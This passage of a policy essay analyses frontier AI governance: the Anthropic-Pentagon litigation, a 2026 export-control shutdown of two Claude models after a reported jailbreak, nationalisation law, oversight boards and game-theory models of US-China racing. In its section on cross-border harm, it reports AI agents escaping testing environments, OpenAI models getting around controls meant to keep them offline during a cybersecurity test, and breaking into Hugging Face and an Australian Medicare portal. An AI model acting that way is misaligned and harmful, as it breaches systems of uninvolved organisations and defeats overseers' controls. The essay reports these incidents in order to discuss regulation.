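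| Due process | Officials owed Anthropic notice and a chance to reply first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Milder measures | No evidence that officials considered any | Officials could reasonably choose a clean break |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The outcome in Washington depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. In a passage quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the word to deceptive or subversive acts because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute. The National Law Review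 warns that the majority's reading could cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

The California ruling gives reasons to doubt that Anthropic could have interfered with military operations. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, since it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government eventually accepted this and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, although the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. The D.C. Circuit still thought the fear was reasonable, because Anthropic admits that it trains some refusals into Claude.

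The courts also drew opposite conclusions from the Pentagon's willingness to keep negotiating after Anthropic had criticised it in public. The D.C. Circuit inferred that the criticism did not cause the exclusion. The district court thought officials wanted to punish Anthropic publicly and then make a deal. It noted that on 4 March, a day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close". Michael had also written the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. The district court has the better explanation for Hegseth's ban on all business with military contractors, which the government conceded had no basis in statute. The contract dispute could more plausibly explain the narrower exclusion of Claude from defence work, which the D.C. Circuit upheld.

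Neither court required the Pentagon to buy Claude. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not bar the rest of the government from using the model. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

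### Two readings of the dispute

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this reading, voters choose a president and a Congress to decide how the country fights, and a supplier that forbids lawful uses replaces their judgement with its own. Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025 offers some support. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. It would be a serious problem for civilian control of the military if an officer had to wait for a company's permission during an operation.

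Amodei replied that the limits concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon could also buy from someone else, since Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A company that declines a sale overrides the government only if the government cannot replace it, and Trump allowed six months for the switch. The charge would be more serious if only Anthropic could supply a model the military needed.

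The other reading is that Anthropic refused uses that the law had failed to limit. A promise to use AI lawfully protects people only as far as the law does. For example, federal agencies have bought records of Americans' movements from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI model could combine such records into profiles of millions of people. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can amend it.

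This reading explains why the refusal had value, but also why the public could rely on it so little. Anthropic could have dropped both limits by signing a new contract, and the Pentagon could have gone to a less cautious company. The surveillance limit also did not protect people abroad, who have no vote in the United States.

Both readings therefore support legislation. If elected representatives should decide how the military uses AI, Congress can do so by statute. If existing law leaves dangerous gaps, Congress can close them, and the limits would then apply whichever company supplied the model. Constitution-like duties on Anthropic would have helped less. A duty to serve every customer for any lawful purpose would have given the Pentagon what it demanded. State ownership would have removed the company's power to refuse without closing the gaps in surveillance law.

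### Objections and replies

Markets and liability do discipline companies, as some people argue, but they don't protect strangers well enough from the largest harms. A developer with an unreliable model loses customers, and one whose model injures someone may have to pay damages. But customers mostly reward a model for what it does for them, not for keeping strangers safe. In the Pentagon dispute, the customer punished the company for keeping restrictions. Liability does protect strangers, but only after the harm, and a victim may struggle to prove which model contributed to an attack. It also works poorly when the damage is more than a company can pay. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion, so the company could probably pay for $1 billion in damage, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Compulsory insurance would help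 with medium-sized losses, but the worst ones require rules that apply before a model is released.

Another objection is that officials may be less restrained than companies. If the California ruling is right, senior officials tried to cripple a company because it criticised them, and a power to license AI models would make that easier. This is a good reason to give any such power to an independent agency with narrow standards rather than a minister or president. But public law also made the officials answer for what they did by filing their reasons in court, where the judge found a four-page memo and compared it with their emails. A member of the public has no similar way to make Anthropic explain why it chose these two limits and not others. The D.C. Circuit's ruling weakens this reply where officials invoke national security, because judges may accept thin reasons and let the hearing come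 later.

Legislatures are also slow. The audits that Illinois requires will not begin until 2028, by which time developers will have replaced their current models several times. A legislature can reduce the delay by leaving details to an agency, as New York has done. But acting quickly has drawbacks too. Michael finished his risk memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and the district court treated the haste as evidence that the reasons were a pretext.

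The objection about incumbents is harder to answer. Economists call it regulatory capture when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, and George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this purpose. Amodei has called for rules covering every American frontier developer, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. He may be sincere, but an established company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more sales than a new rival can. Its staff may also be the only people with enough expertise to advise or work for the regulator.

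How much regulation protects incumbents depends on the rule. A $1 million audit would add less than 1 percent to the cost of a $140 million training run, and Illinois exempts smaller developers from audits, so disclosure rules of this kind are unlikely to protect incumbents much. A licence is more dangerous, because an agency that dislikes a newcomer, or is too easily influenced by the newcomer's rivals, can keep it out altogether. A company that publishes its weights would be especially likely to be excluded if the standards assumed that every developer can monitor its users. Clear standards and access to a court would make it harder to exclude newcomers, and free speech law may require a licensing system to have both anyway.

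### Hall's constitution for companies

Hall thinks companies should write constitutions for themselves as well as for their models, without waiting for legislation. He calls Anthropic's model constitution "enlightened absolutism, written down", because the company alone controls the document. He compares it to the rule of Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century Prussian king who favoured religious tolerance and a free press but left no institution that could hold his successors to them.

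Hall's main historical example is England after the revolution of 1688. The Crown had often broken the terms of its loans, so lenders charged it high interest. After the revolution, it needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or loan terms, and Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a monarch who cheated. Hall, following the economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast, calls this arrangement self-enforcing because each side had reasons to keep the bargain after making it. He concludes that someone outside a company must be able to penalize it for breaking its promises.

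As a first step, Hall proposes that Anthropic set up an external board of five to seven people. Its only task would be to prevent a dictatorship, whether by the company, a government or an AI system. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety evaluations, deployment decisions and internal deliberations. The board could delay any deployment by 90 days for an independent review, by its own vote or after a formal petition from employees. If Anthropic would not grant that power, the board could at least warn the public.

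Hall also addresses the worry that a company that binds itself will lose to rivals that do not. He suggests that the company could make its promise conditional on OpenAI and Google DeepMind accepting equivalent checks, as states do in arms control. He adds that credible limits might attract researchers who fear concentrated power.

A company could adopt the proposal without waiting for Congress, and employees often know about a danger before any regulator does. The proposal's weakness is enforcement. Hall's model is Meta's Oversight Board, which can reverse the company's decisions on individual posts but can only recommend changes to its policies. A contract also protects the public only if someone outside the company is able and willing to sue over it. Much would depend on who appointed and paid the members, and on whether a 90-day delay is long enough to change the company's mind.

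Such a board might not have helped in the Pentagon dispute either. It could have backed Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance, but it could not have stopped Hegseth from blacklisting the company. He complained about "unelected tech executives" deciding what the military may do, and he could have said the same of unelected outsiders with the power to delay a deployment. Congress could address that complaint by requiring these boards by law and deciding who appoints their members.

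## Frontier AI run or directed by a national government

A government that wants more control over frontier AI than regulation provides can set terms as a customer, restrict whom a developer may serve, order a developer to work for it, buy shares in the company, or own the whole effort. Nationalisation means the state takes ownership, while government direction leaves the company private. The table summarises the American law.

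| Form of control | Legal source | Who must approve it | What a court can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | Procurement statutes and the contract | The buying agency, with money from Congress | Breach of contract, unfair awards, punishment for speech |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The Commerce Department | Constitutional claims; orders plainly outside the statute |
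| Compulsory orders | Defense Production Act of 1950 | The president, or an agency acting for him | Whether the act covers the order; constitutional claims |
| Equity stake | A statute that funds or requires the purchase | Congress, and the company if the sale is voluntary | The agency's authority; compensation for a forced transfer |
| Ownership of an existing developer | A new statute, or a negotiated purchase | Congress | Authority and compensation |
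| New state project | A founding statute and a budget | Congress | Constitutional claims by people whom the project harms |

Procurement gives a government the least control, because a supplier can refuse the terms, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" of Claude.

### Compulsory orders, seizure and shares

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept a contract he considers necessary for national defence and to fill it before other orders. The blogger jhallard writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that governments have used the act to expand aluminium and titanium production and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

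The act applies more clearly to an existing AI model than to one the developer would have to retrain. The government could probably order access to a model that the company already sells. A version without the model's refusals would be a product that does not exist, and jhallard points out that the act may not allow the government to order such a product, even for ventilators or masks. The developer could also argue that an order to change what its model writes violates its freedom of speech.

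A president might instead use the act to cut off private developers' computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a government project could claim so much computing power that companies had too little left for frontier training. This would stop private rivals without the government owning them. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that it is contested whether this is feasible. The act allows control of a civilian market only if the material is scarce and essential to defence, and the president could not otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting normal supply.

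A president who tried to seize a developer outright would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three, about eight weeks after the seizure. Justice Hugo Black held that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that Truman had neither. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, then permitted seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. Congress let the act's seizure power lapse in 1953.

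Courts now rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when Congress had opposed it. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes. Under Jackson's test, a president has wide scope to use a power that Congress has granted, such as export control, but very little scope to take over an AI company by decree.

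Even if Congress authorised a takeover, the government would have to pay for it. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", normally market value, when the government takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so a developer's claim might cover its model weights as well as its buildings and chips. At its reported valuation of more than $900 billion, Anthropic alone would cost roughly as much as a year of American defence spending. The government can usually take the property first and pay later, so the duty to pay makes nationalisation expensive without preventing it. A rule that only restricts a developer's business is much less likely to require compensation. To decide whether it does, courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's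 action.

Article 15 of Germany's constitution lets the legislature transfer "means of production" to public ownership in return for compensation, though no legislature has ever used it.

Buying shares is cheaper, but the size of a stake is a poor guide to control. In August 2025, the US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, paying largely with grants it had already promised, and took no board seat. In 2021, a Chinese state fund received a board seat at a major ByteDance subsidiary after buying only 1 percent of it.

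Proposals for AI developers go further. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would claim 50 percent of every "systemically important" AI company, from developers to chipmakers, and make yearly payments to every American. A few weeks after Sanders introduced it, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly took his own proposal to Trump administration officials. The Sanders bill aims mainly to share profits, but a 50 percent voting stake would also give the government great influence over who runs these companies. Investors who received nothing in return would probably demand compensation. The government would also have a conflict of interest, since earning money from a developer gives it a reason to regulate that developer gently.

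### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to take two AI models off the market. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5 was the same model with some protections removed, and Anthropic offered it to a limited group, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

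The government was reacting to a reported jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's protections. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the report to security researchers at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it to the Treasury secretary. Amazon is both a major investor in Anthropic and a competitor.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find too. Rasser complains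 that officials settled the matter in private and published no finding, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

#### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

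Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of American allies. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) notes that officials have fairly regularly used private letters of this kind against specific buyers of chips and chipmaking equipment in China, but never so broadly.

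The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* explains that the act requires the president to set up an interagency process for new controls on emerging technologies. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the directive had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A court might have ruled that the review was required.

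It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department did not already have that power.

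The government had two possible replies. The first was that a rival could distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein raises the second reply, that an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology. This is more plausible, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block such answers. The export rules therefore gave the government a reasonable case for controlling the weights or some of the models' output, but a weak case for a worldwide ban on access.

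#### Effects abroad and in court

Customers outside the United States lost both models without warning. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) rejects the idea that Washington deliberately used a "kill switch" against Europe, and this view is supported by the fact that Americans lost access too. But any European company that had built its product on Fable 5 was cut off whatever Washington intended, and it had no say in the decision.

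Legion, an American customer that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It argued that no statute authorised the directive. Congress has exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the general statute that lets courts review whether an agency acted reasonably. A challenger must instead show that the order violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the agency's power. In 2025, the Supreme Court compared the second kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

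No court decided whether the directive was lawful. On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, it lifted the controls on both models. Legion then withdrew its case, as Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The steel companies won unusually quickly in 1952, but a ruling on the AI directive at the same speed would have come more than a month after the controls were lifted.

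Anthropic also made concessions, saying it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release (Fortune, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Executive Order 14409, issued only ten days before the directive, had said that early government access would be voluntary, but developers have a strong reason to grant it when officials have just shut down a competitor's product.

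Rasser wants Congress to replace this improvisation with a new review agency that would test each frontier model for 30 days before release. If someone later reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then impose a temporary measure suited to the danger, such as a patch, closer monitoring or restricted access. The measure would lapse unless the agency published an independently checked, written decision within 30 days, and courts could review it. The existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation could provide the technical staff, although it has only about 30 people. Such an agency could have checked Amazon's report before hundreds of millions of people lost a product, or soon afterwards.

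### How far the constitution would restrain a state project

A constitutional right restrains officials only if someone can discover a violation, bring a case and get a remedy. A state AI project could make each of these harder, which would weaken one argument for moving frontier AI into government, that the constitution would then bind the developer directly.

American federal courts hear a case only if the person suing can show a concrete injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they believed the government would intercept their calls to contacts abroad. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four. The challengers could not prove that the government was listening to them or soon would be, and the government kept its targets secret. If a government AI model secretly profiled someone,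 that person would have the same difficulty proving an injury.

Secrecy can also end a case that someone is entitled to bring. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and a judge may dismiss the case if it cannot continue safely without that evidence. In 2010, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by five men who said that the CIA had secretly flown them to prisons abroad and that interrogators there had tortured them. The privilege also applies in commercial disputes. *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* (Lidgett, 2026) reports that the government used it in August 2026 to defeat a patent and copyright claim over software that identifies objects.

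Emergency powers also weaken Congress's control. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare an emergency and gain access to more than a hundred special powers. The president can veto a resolution to end the emergency, so Congress may need a two-thirds vote in both houses to end it. Courts sometimes intervene, as in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency statute. But a classified AI programme could be harder to challenge in court, because the people it affected might not know it existed, whereas importers knew exactly what they had paid in tariffs.

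Who controls the model may matter more than any of these rules. Unlawful government programmes have usually needed many people, some of whom refuse, resign or talk to the press. A president with a model that can do their work would need them less. If the president's appointees also supervised the model's training, they could train it not to refuse, and no outside supplier could object.

People could still use the constitution to challenge some of a state project's decisions. If officials openly denied a scientist access to the model because of her politics, she would know about it and could sue. For secret uses, the public would have to rely mostly on checks within government, such as congressional committees, independent auditors and officials who are free to report wrongdoing.

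### A plan for a single American project

Hastings-Woodhouse designs checks of this kind for a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive field. The paper assumes that the US government has already brought development under its direct control and does not argue that it should. It announces four priorities but names only three: to keep assessing how hard it is to make such AI safe, to remain able to abandon the race, and to plan from the start for what happens after AGI exists. It then proposes seven safety features:

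- **Information escalation:** staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a listed dangerous capability appears.
- **Pause protocols:** any member of the technical staff can halt a training run briefly, and longer pauses need approval from more senior people.
- **Board oversight:** a civilian-led board of technical experts approves or refuses major training runs and internal uses of a model.
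- **Audit and risk monitoring:** one team examines safety practices, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
- **Geopolitics division:** specialists follow foreign progress and prepare for crises, including theft of the weights and an internal power grab.
- **Verification project:** researchers develop ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
- **Automated research plan:** the board limits what AI models may do in the project's own research.

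The board would have the most important job, reviewing a model before and after its main training, before internal use, and whenever staff wanted to give it more access. Each time, the technical team would have to present evidence that the next step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that nobody will yet be able to produce such evidence for very advanced models, so the project would probably have to pause.

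The board's weak point is its independence. Hastings-Woodhouse partly models the board on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has five members, no more than three of them from the same political party. That body can only make recommendations, while the AI board would need binding power from Congress. But the Supreme Court has widened the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies in recent years, so a president who wanted to continue a training run might be able to replace the members who had voted to stop it. Rasser's review agency would have the same problem, even though he proposes fixed terms for its leaders.

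Hastings-Woodhouse confines the board to technical safety but otherwise leaves the concentration of power outside the paper's scope. As a result, the plan deals much better with accidents than with abuse by the people in charge. A citizen whom the project secretly harmed would still struggle to get a court to hear the case.

### One state project or several companies

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The case for government control of such a programme rests largely on security and safety. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights. A single project could also set one threshold for pausing, without the risk of a less cautious American company overtaking it.

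These reasons do not require state ownership. The government can help companies guard their model weights, as it already helps defence contractors with security, and a statute could make every American developer pause at the same threshold. The case for nationalisation is stronger if companies are hiding dangers that an outside regulator cannot find. Even then, a Chinese competitor would pressure a state project just as it does a company, and officials who had promised to win might be slower to stop.

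Opponents doubt that governments would use this power well. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised the June directive in *The Fable Fiasco*. It argued that all software has flaws that need patching, and asked whether the government can now switch off any American developer when a flaw appears. This objection is stronger against giving officials broad discretion than against public ownership.

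The practical objection is that the government might destroy what it took over. jhallard, who worked for several years on the technical side of a frontier developer, imagines officials forcing Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. A few senior safety researchers leave, reorganisations slow the remaining staff, and investors become nervous. By the time the government rescues the company and adds security clearances and paperwork, other developers have moved ahead. This scenario is hypothetical, and the Manhattan Project shows that a government can recruit excellent scientists. But those scientists were working in wartime and had few comparable places to go, whereas leading AI researchers can move to another company within weeks.

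The Apollo programme offers a more open model than the Manhattan Project, which was so secret that most members of Congress did not know what they were funding. Apollo belonged to NASA, a civilian agency with a public budget, and private contractors did most of the work. After a fire killed three astronauts during a test in 1967, committees in both houses of Congress held hearings on what had gone wrong. An Apollo-style programme for AI would add a public developer alongside the private ones, and could build public computing centres and pay for safety research. Keeping it open would be difficult because a model that can find flaws in banking software is much more useful to a spy agency than a Moon rocket is.

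Developing frontier AI in several companies usually spreads power more widely than developing it in one state project. A user can switch models, a researcher can resign and join a competitor, and the government can investigate a company without investigating itself. A single state project would remove both the competitors and the outside regulator. A company can also refuse a demand from the president that a government department would be expected to obey.

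But several companies are not always independent centres of power. They rely on a few suppliers of chips and cloud computing, and Amazon's part in the June directive shows how much influence such a supplier can have. The executive can also direct private companies without taking on the duties of ownership. During those 18 days in June, Anthropic's customers had neither a constitutional claim against the company nor a quick way to challenge the government.

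Nationalisation would be easier to defend if one company gained so large a lead that users had no alternative. The choice would then be between a private monopoly and a public one, and it would matter more that the constitution directly limits a government and that voters can replace it. But a single president would still control the public monopoly unless several states owned it together.

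## Why one country's law may not be enough

Supporters of a treaty or an international body for frontier AI rely mainly on three arguments. An AI model trained in one country can harm people in another. Those people have no vote in the country that regulates the developer. And a country that restrains its developers may fall behind one that does not.

The arguments support different remedies. Harm across borders requires quick warnings, help with investigations and compensation. Because other countries have no vote, they need a forum where they have a say. Rivalry requires limits that the leading states accept together and can check, but those states could negotiate them without consulting anyone else.

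### Harm across borders

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by operating other software, and it can reach a computer on another continent as easily as one nearby.

A government can respond to such an intrusion only once it knows about it. American state laws do little to help, because they require developers to report incidents to state officials rather than to the foreign government whose system was involved. Once Australia knows, it can close a portal and repair any flaw, but holding the developer to account is harder. Australian computer crime law covers acts abroad that have results in Australia, but the basic offence requires a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised. That would be difficult to prove if an agent did something its operators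 had not expected. The privacy regulator could seek a fine only if the agent had mishandled personal information.

Australian investigators would also need American help to search a developer's records in California or question its engineers. Australia has no AI statute like the EU's because its government decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws. It could pass one and threaten to shut a developer out of its market, but with about 28 million people, it has much less leverage than the EU, which has 450 million.

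The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* says that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta have all escaped their testing environments and reached other organisations' systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'* points out that such risks don't depend on which country's company made the model. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in criticising American policy, but on this point it agrees with *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025), which says that neither the US nor China can fully address AI's risks alone.

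These incidents are a good reason for a treaty on warnings and evidence, but a weaker one for international limits on development, because states already deal with most cross-border crime by helping one another's police. The case for limits depends on irreversible harms, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or the spread of a dangerous model's weights.

### People abroad have no vote

European customers had no say in the June directive that cut them off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. People abroad also have no say when a developer releases a model that might endanger them. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned of an extinction-level threat from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). These lawmakers want binding limits on it, but the leading American developers are subject mainly to American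 law.

People's lack of a vote on another country's AI decisions does not by itself justify an international body. Interest rate decisions by the US central bank can cause a recession abroad, yet few people think foreigners should vote on them. The argument is stronger if a decision exposes people to a serious physical danger that their own government cannot keep out. Even then, an international body would give votes to governments, and many governments do not answer to their own citizens. The argument therefore supports an equal vote for every state less clearly than it supports a duty to share test results and consult other countries before a dangerous release.

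### Rivalry in numbers

A simple model makes the argument from rivalry easier to examine. Suppose two states each choose whether to race ahead with frontier AI or restrain their developers, and each gets a payoff that is higher the better the outcome is for that state. If both restrain, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0.

Racing is then always the better choice, because it gives a state 4 instead of 3 if the rival shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had shown restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a game of this kind between the United States and China. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth there, but the two states end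 up sabotaging each other.

An agreement can change the result if each state has some chance of catching the other cheating. Suppose a state caught in time gets only 1 instead of 4, because its rival starts racing too. If the chance of detection is *p*, a state that cheats can expect 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. When *p* is above one third, this is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement. An agreement can therefore work even if most cheating would go unnoticed, though how inspectors would detect cheating is a difficult technical question.

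"In time" means before the cheat gains a lead that its rival cannot close. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, concludes that verification becomes less effective as states come to believe that AGI is near, because they have less time to punish a cheat. A chance of detection that was high enough five years before AGI might be too low in the final year.

#### Adding the risk of disaster

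Now suppose racing by one or both states brings a chance *q* of a disaster that gives each state a payoff of −10 instead of its normal one. A state that races alone then has an expected payoff of 4(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 4 − 14*q*. The table shows the results without detection.

| What the states do | Expected payoff to the state | Payoff if *q* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| It races and its rival restrains | 4 − 14*q* | 2.6 |
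| It restrains and its rival races | −10*q* | −1 |
| Both race | 1 − 11*q* | −0.1 |

If *q* is above 1/14, or about 7 percent, a state that races alone does worse than it would if both states held back. Neither state then has a reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping, even if nobody can detect cheating.

Mutual racing is still stable. At a 10 percent risk, a state that stops while its rival continues gets −1 instead of −0.1, because it still faces the disaster and also loses the race. The game is now a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone, so a hunter who doubts his partner goes after the rabbit. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that competition over AI resembles a stag hunt more than a race, and that preventing dangerous mistakes is part of the stag.

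In the model, the trust that states need also depends on the risk of disaster, *q*. Restraint is the better choice for a state if it thinks the chance that its rival will restrain is above (1 − *q*)/13*q*. That threshold is 69 percent if the risk is 10 percent, and 31 percent if the risk is 20 percent. Two governments that both fear a disaster could therefore still race because neither trusts the other.

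### How the assumptions affect the result

The model assumes that two equal states choose once, at the same time, and that both know the payoffs. It also assumes that mutual restraint carries no risk and that a second racer adds no further risk. If each racer instead added an independent chance *q* of disaster, mutual racing would no longer be stable when *q* exceeded 1/11, or about 9 percent. A state would then do better to stop even if its rival kept racing, because stopping would reduce the risk.

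Dario Amodei would reject a fixed *q*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues against treating AI development as a roll of dice with set odds, because the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. This criticism is fair, but in the model, safer methods also give states less reason to keep their agreement. If these methods cut the risk from 10 percent to 5, a lone racer's payoff rises from 2.6 to 3.3, so cheating again becomes the better choice unless the other state can detect it.

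The states may also disagree about the risk that racing leads to disaster. Suppose American officials put it at 20 percent and Chinese officials at 2 percent. China then expects a payoff of 3.72 from racing alone, so it would race even if the United States held back. American officials who foresee this expect −1.2 from racing too and −2 from holding back, so they would also race, despite their higher estimate of the risk.

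Verification could still make the agreement work. If detecting a violation in time also prevented the disaster, a 26 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter a state that put the risk of disaster at 2 percent. The agreement has to be strict enough to deter whichever government is less worried about that risk.

#### Unequal gains

China and the United States might not gain equally from restraint. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Global Times similarly warns that "arms control" could write existing technological gaps into international rules. If mutual restraint were worth only 2 to China instead of 3, the chance of detection needed to deter Chinese cheating would double from one third to two thirds. Without detection, the risk of disaster would have to exceed 1/7, or about 14 percent,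 to deter cheating.

Salib proposes threatening to restrict trade with China, which would make racing less attractive. A more generous deal could have the same effect by making restraint worth more. In an earlier Lawfare article, Simon Goldstein and Salib argued that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because a truce would let both countries obtain transformative AI at about the same time and preserve the balance of power. The two positions are compatible, but together they mean that an American government would have to give up some of its lead to get a voluntary agreement.

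The prize for racing alone may also be larger than 4. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) assumes that AI could greatly increase a state's power. In the version without disasters, if racing alone were worth 8, only a detection rate above 71 percent would deter cheating. Someone who expects AI to bring military dominance and doubts that inspectors could reach that rate has a good reason to oppose a treaty.

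### Martin and Kelly's case for restraint

The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful about the rivalry, arguing in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In the model above, however, without a risk of disaster or a reasonable chance of detection, each state does better by racing. If the risk is above 7 percent, restraint is rational for a state that expects its rival to show restraint, but not for one that strongly expects its rival to race.

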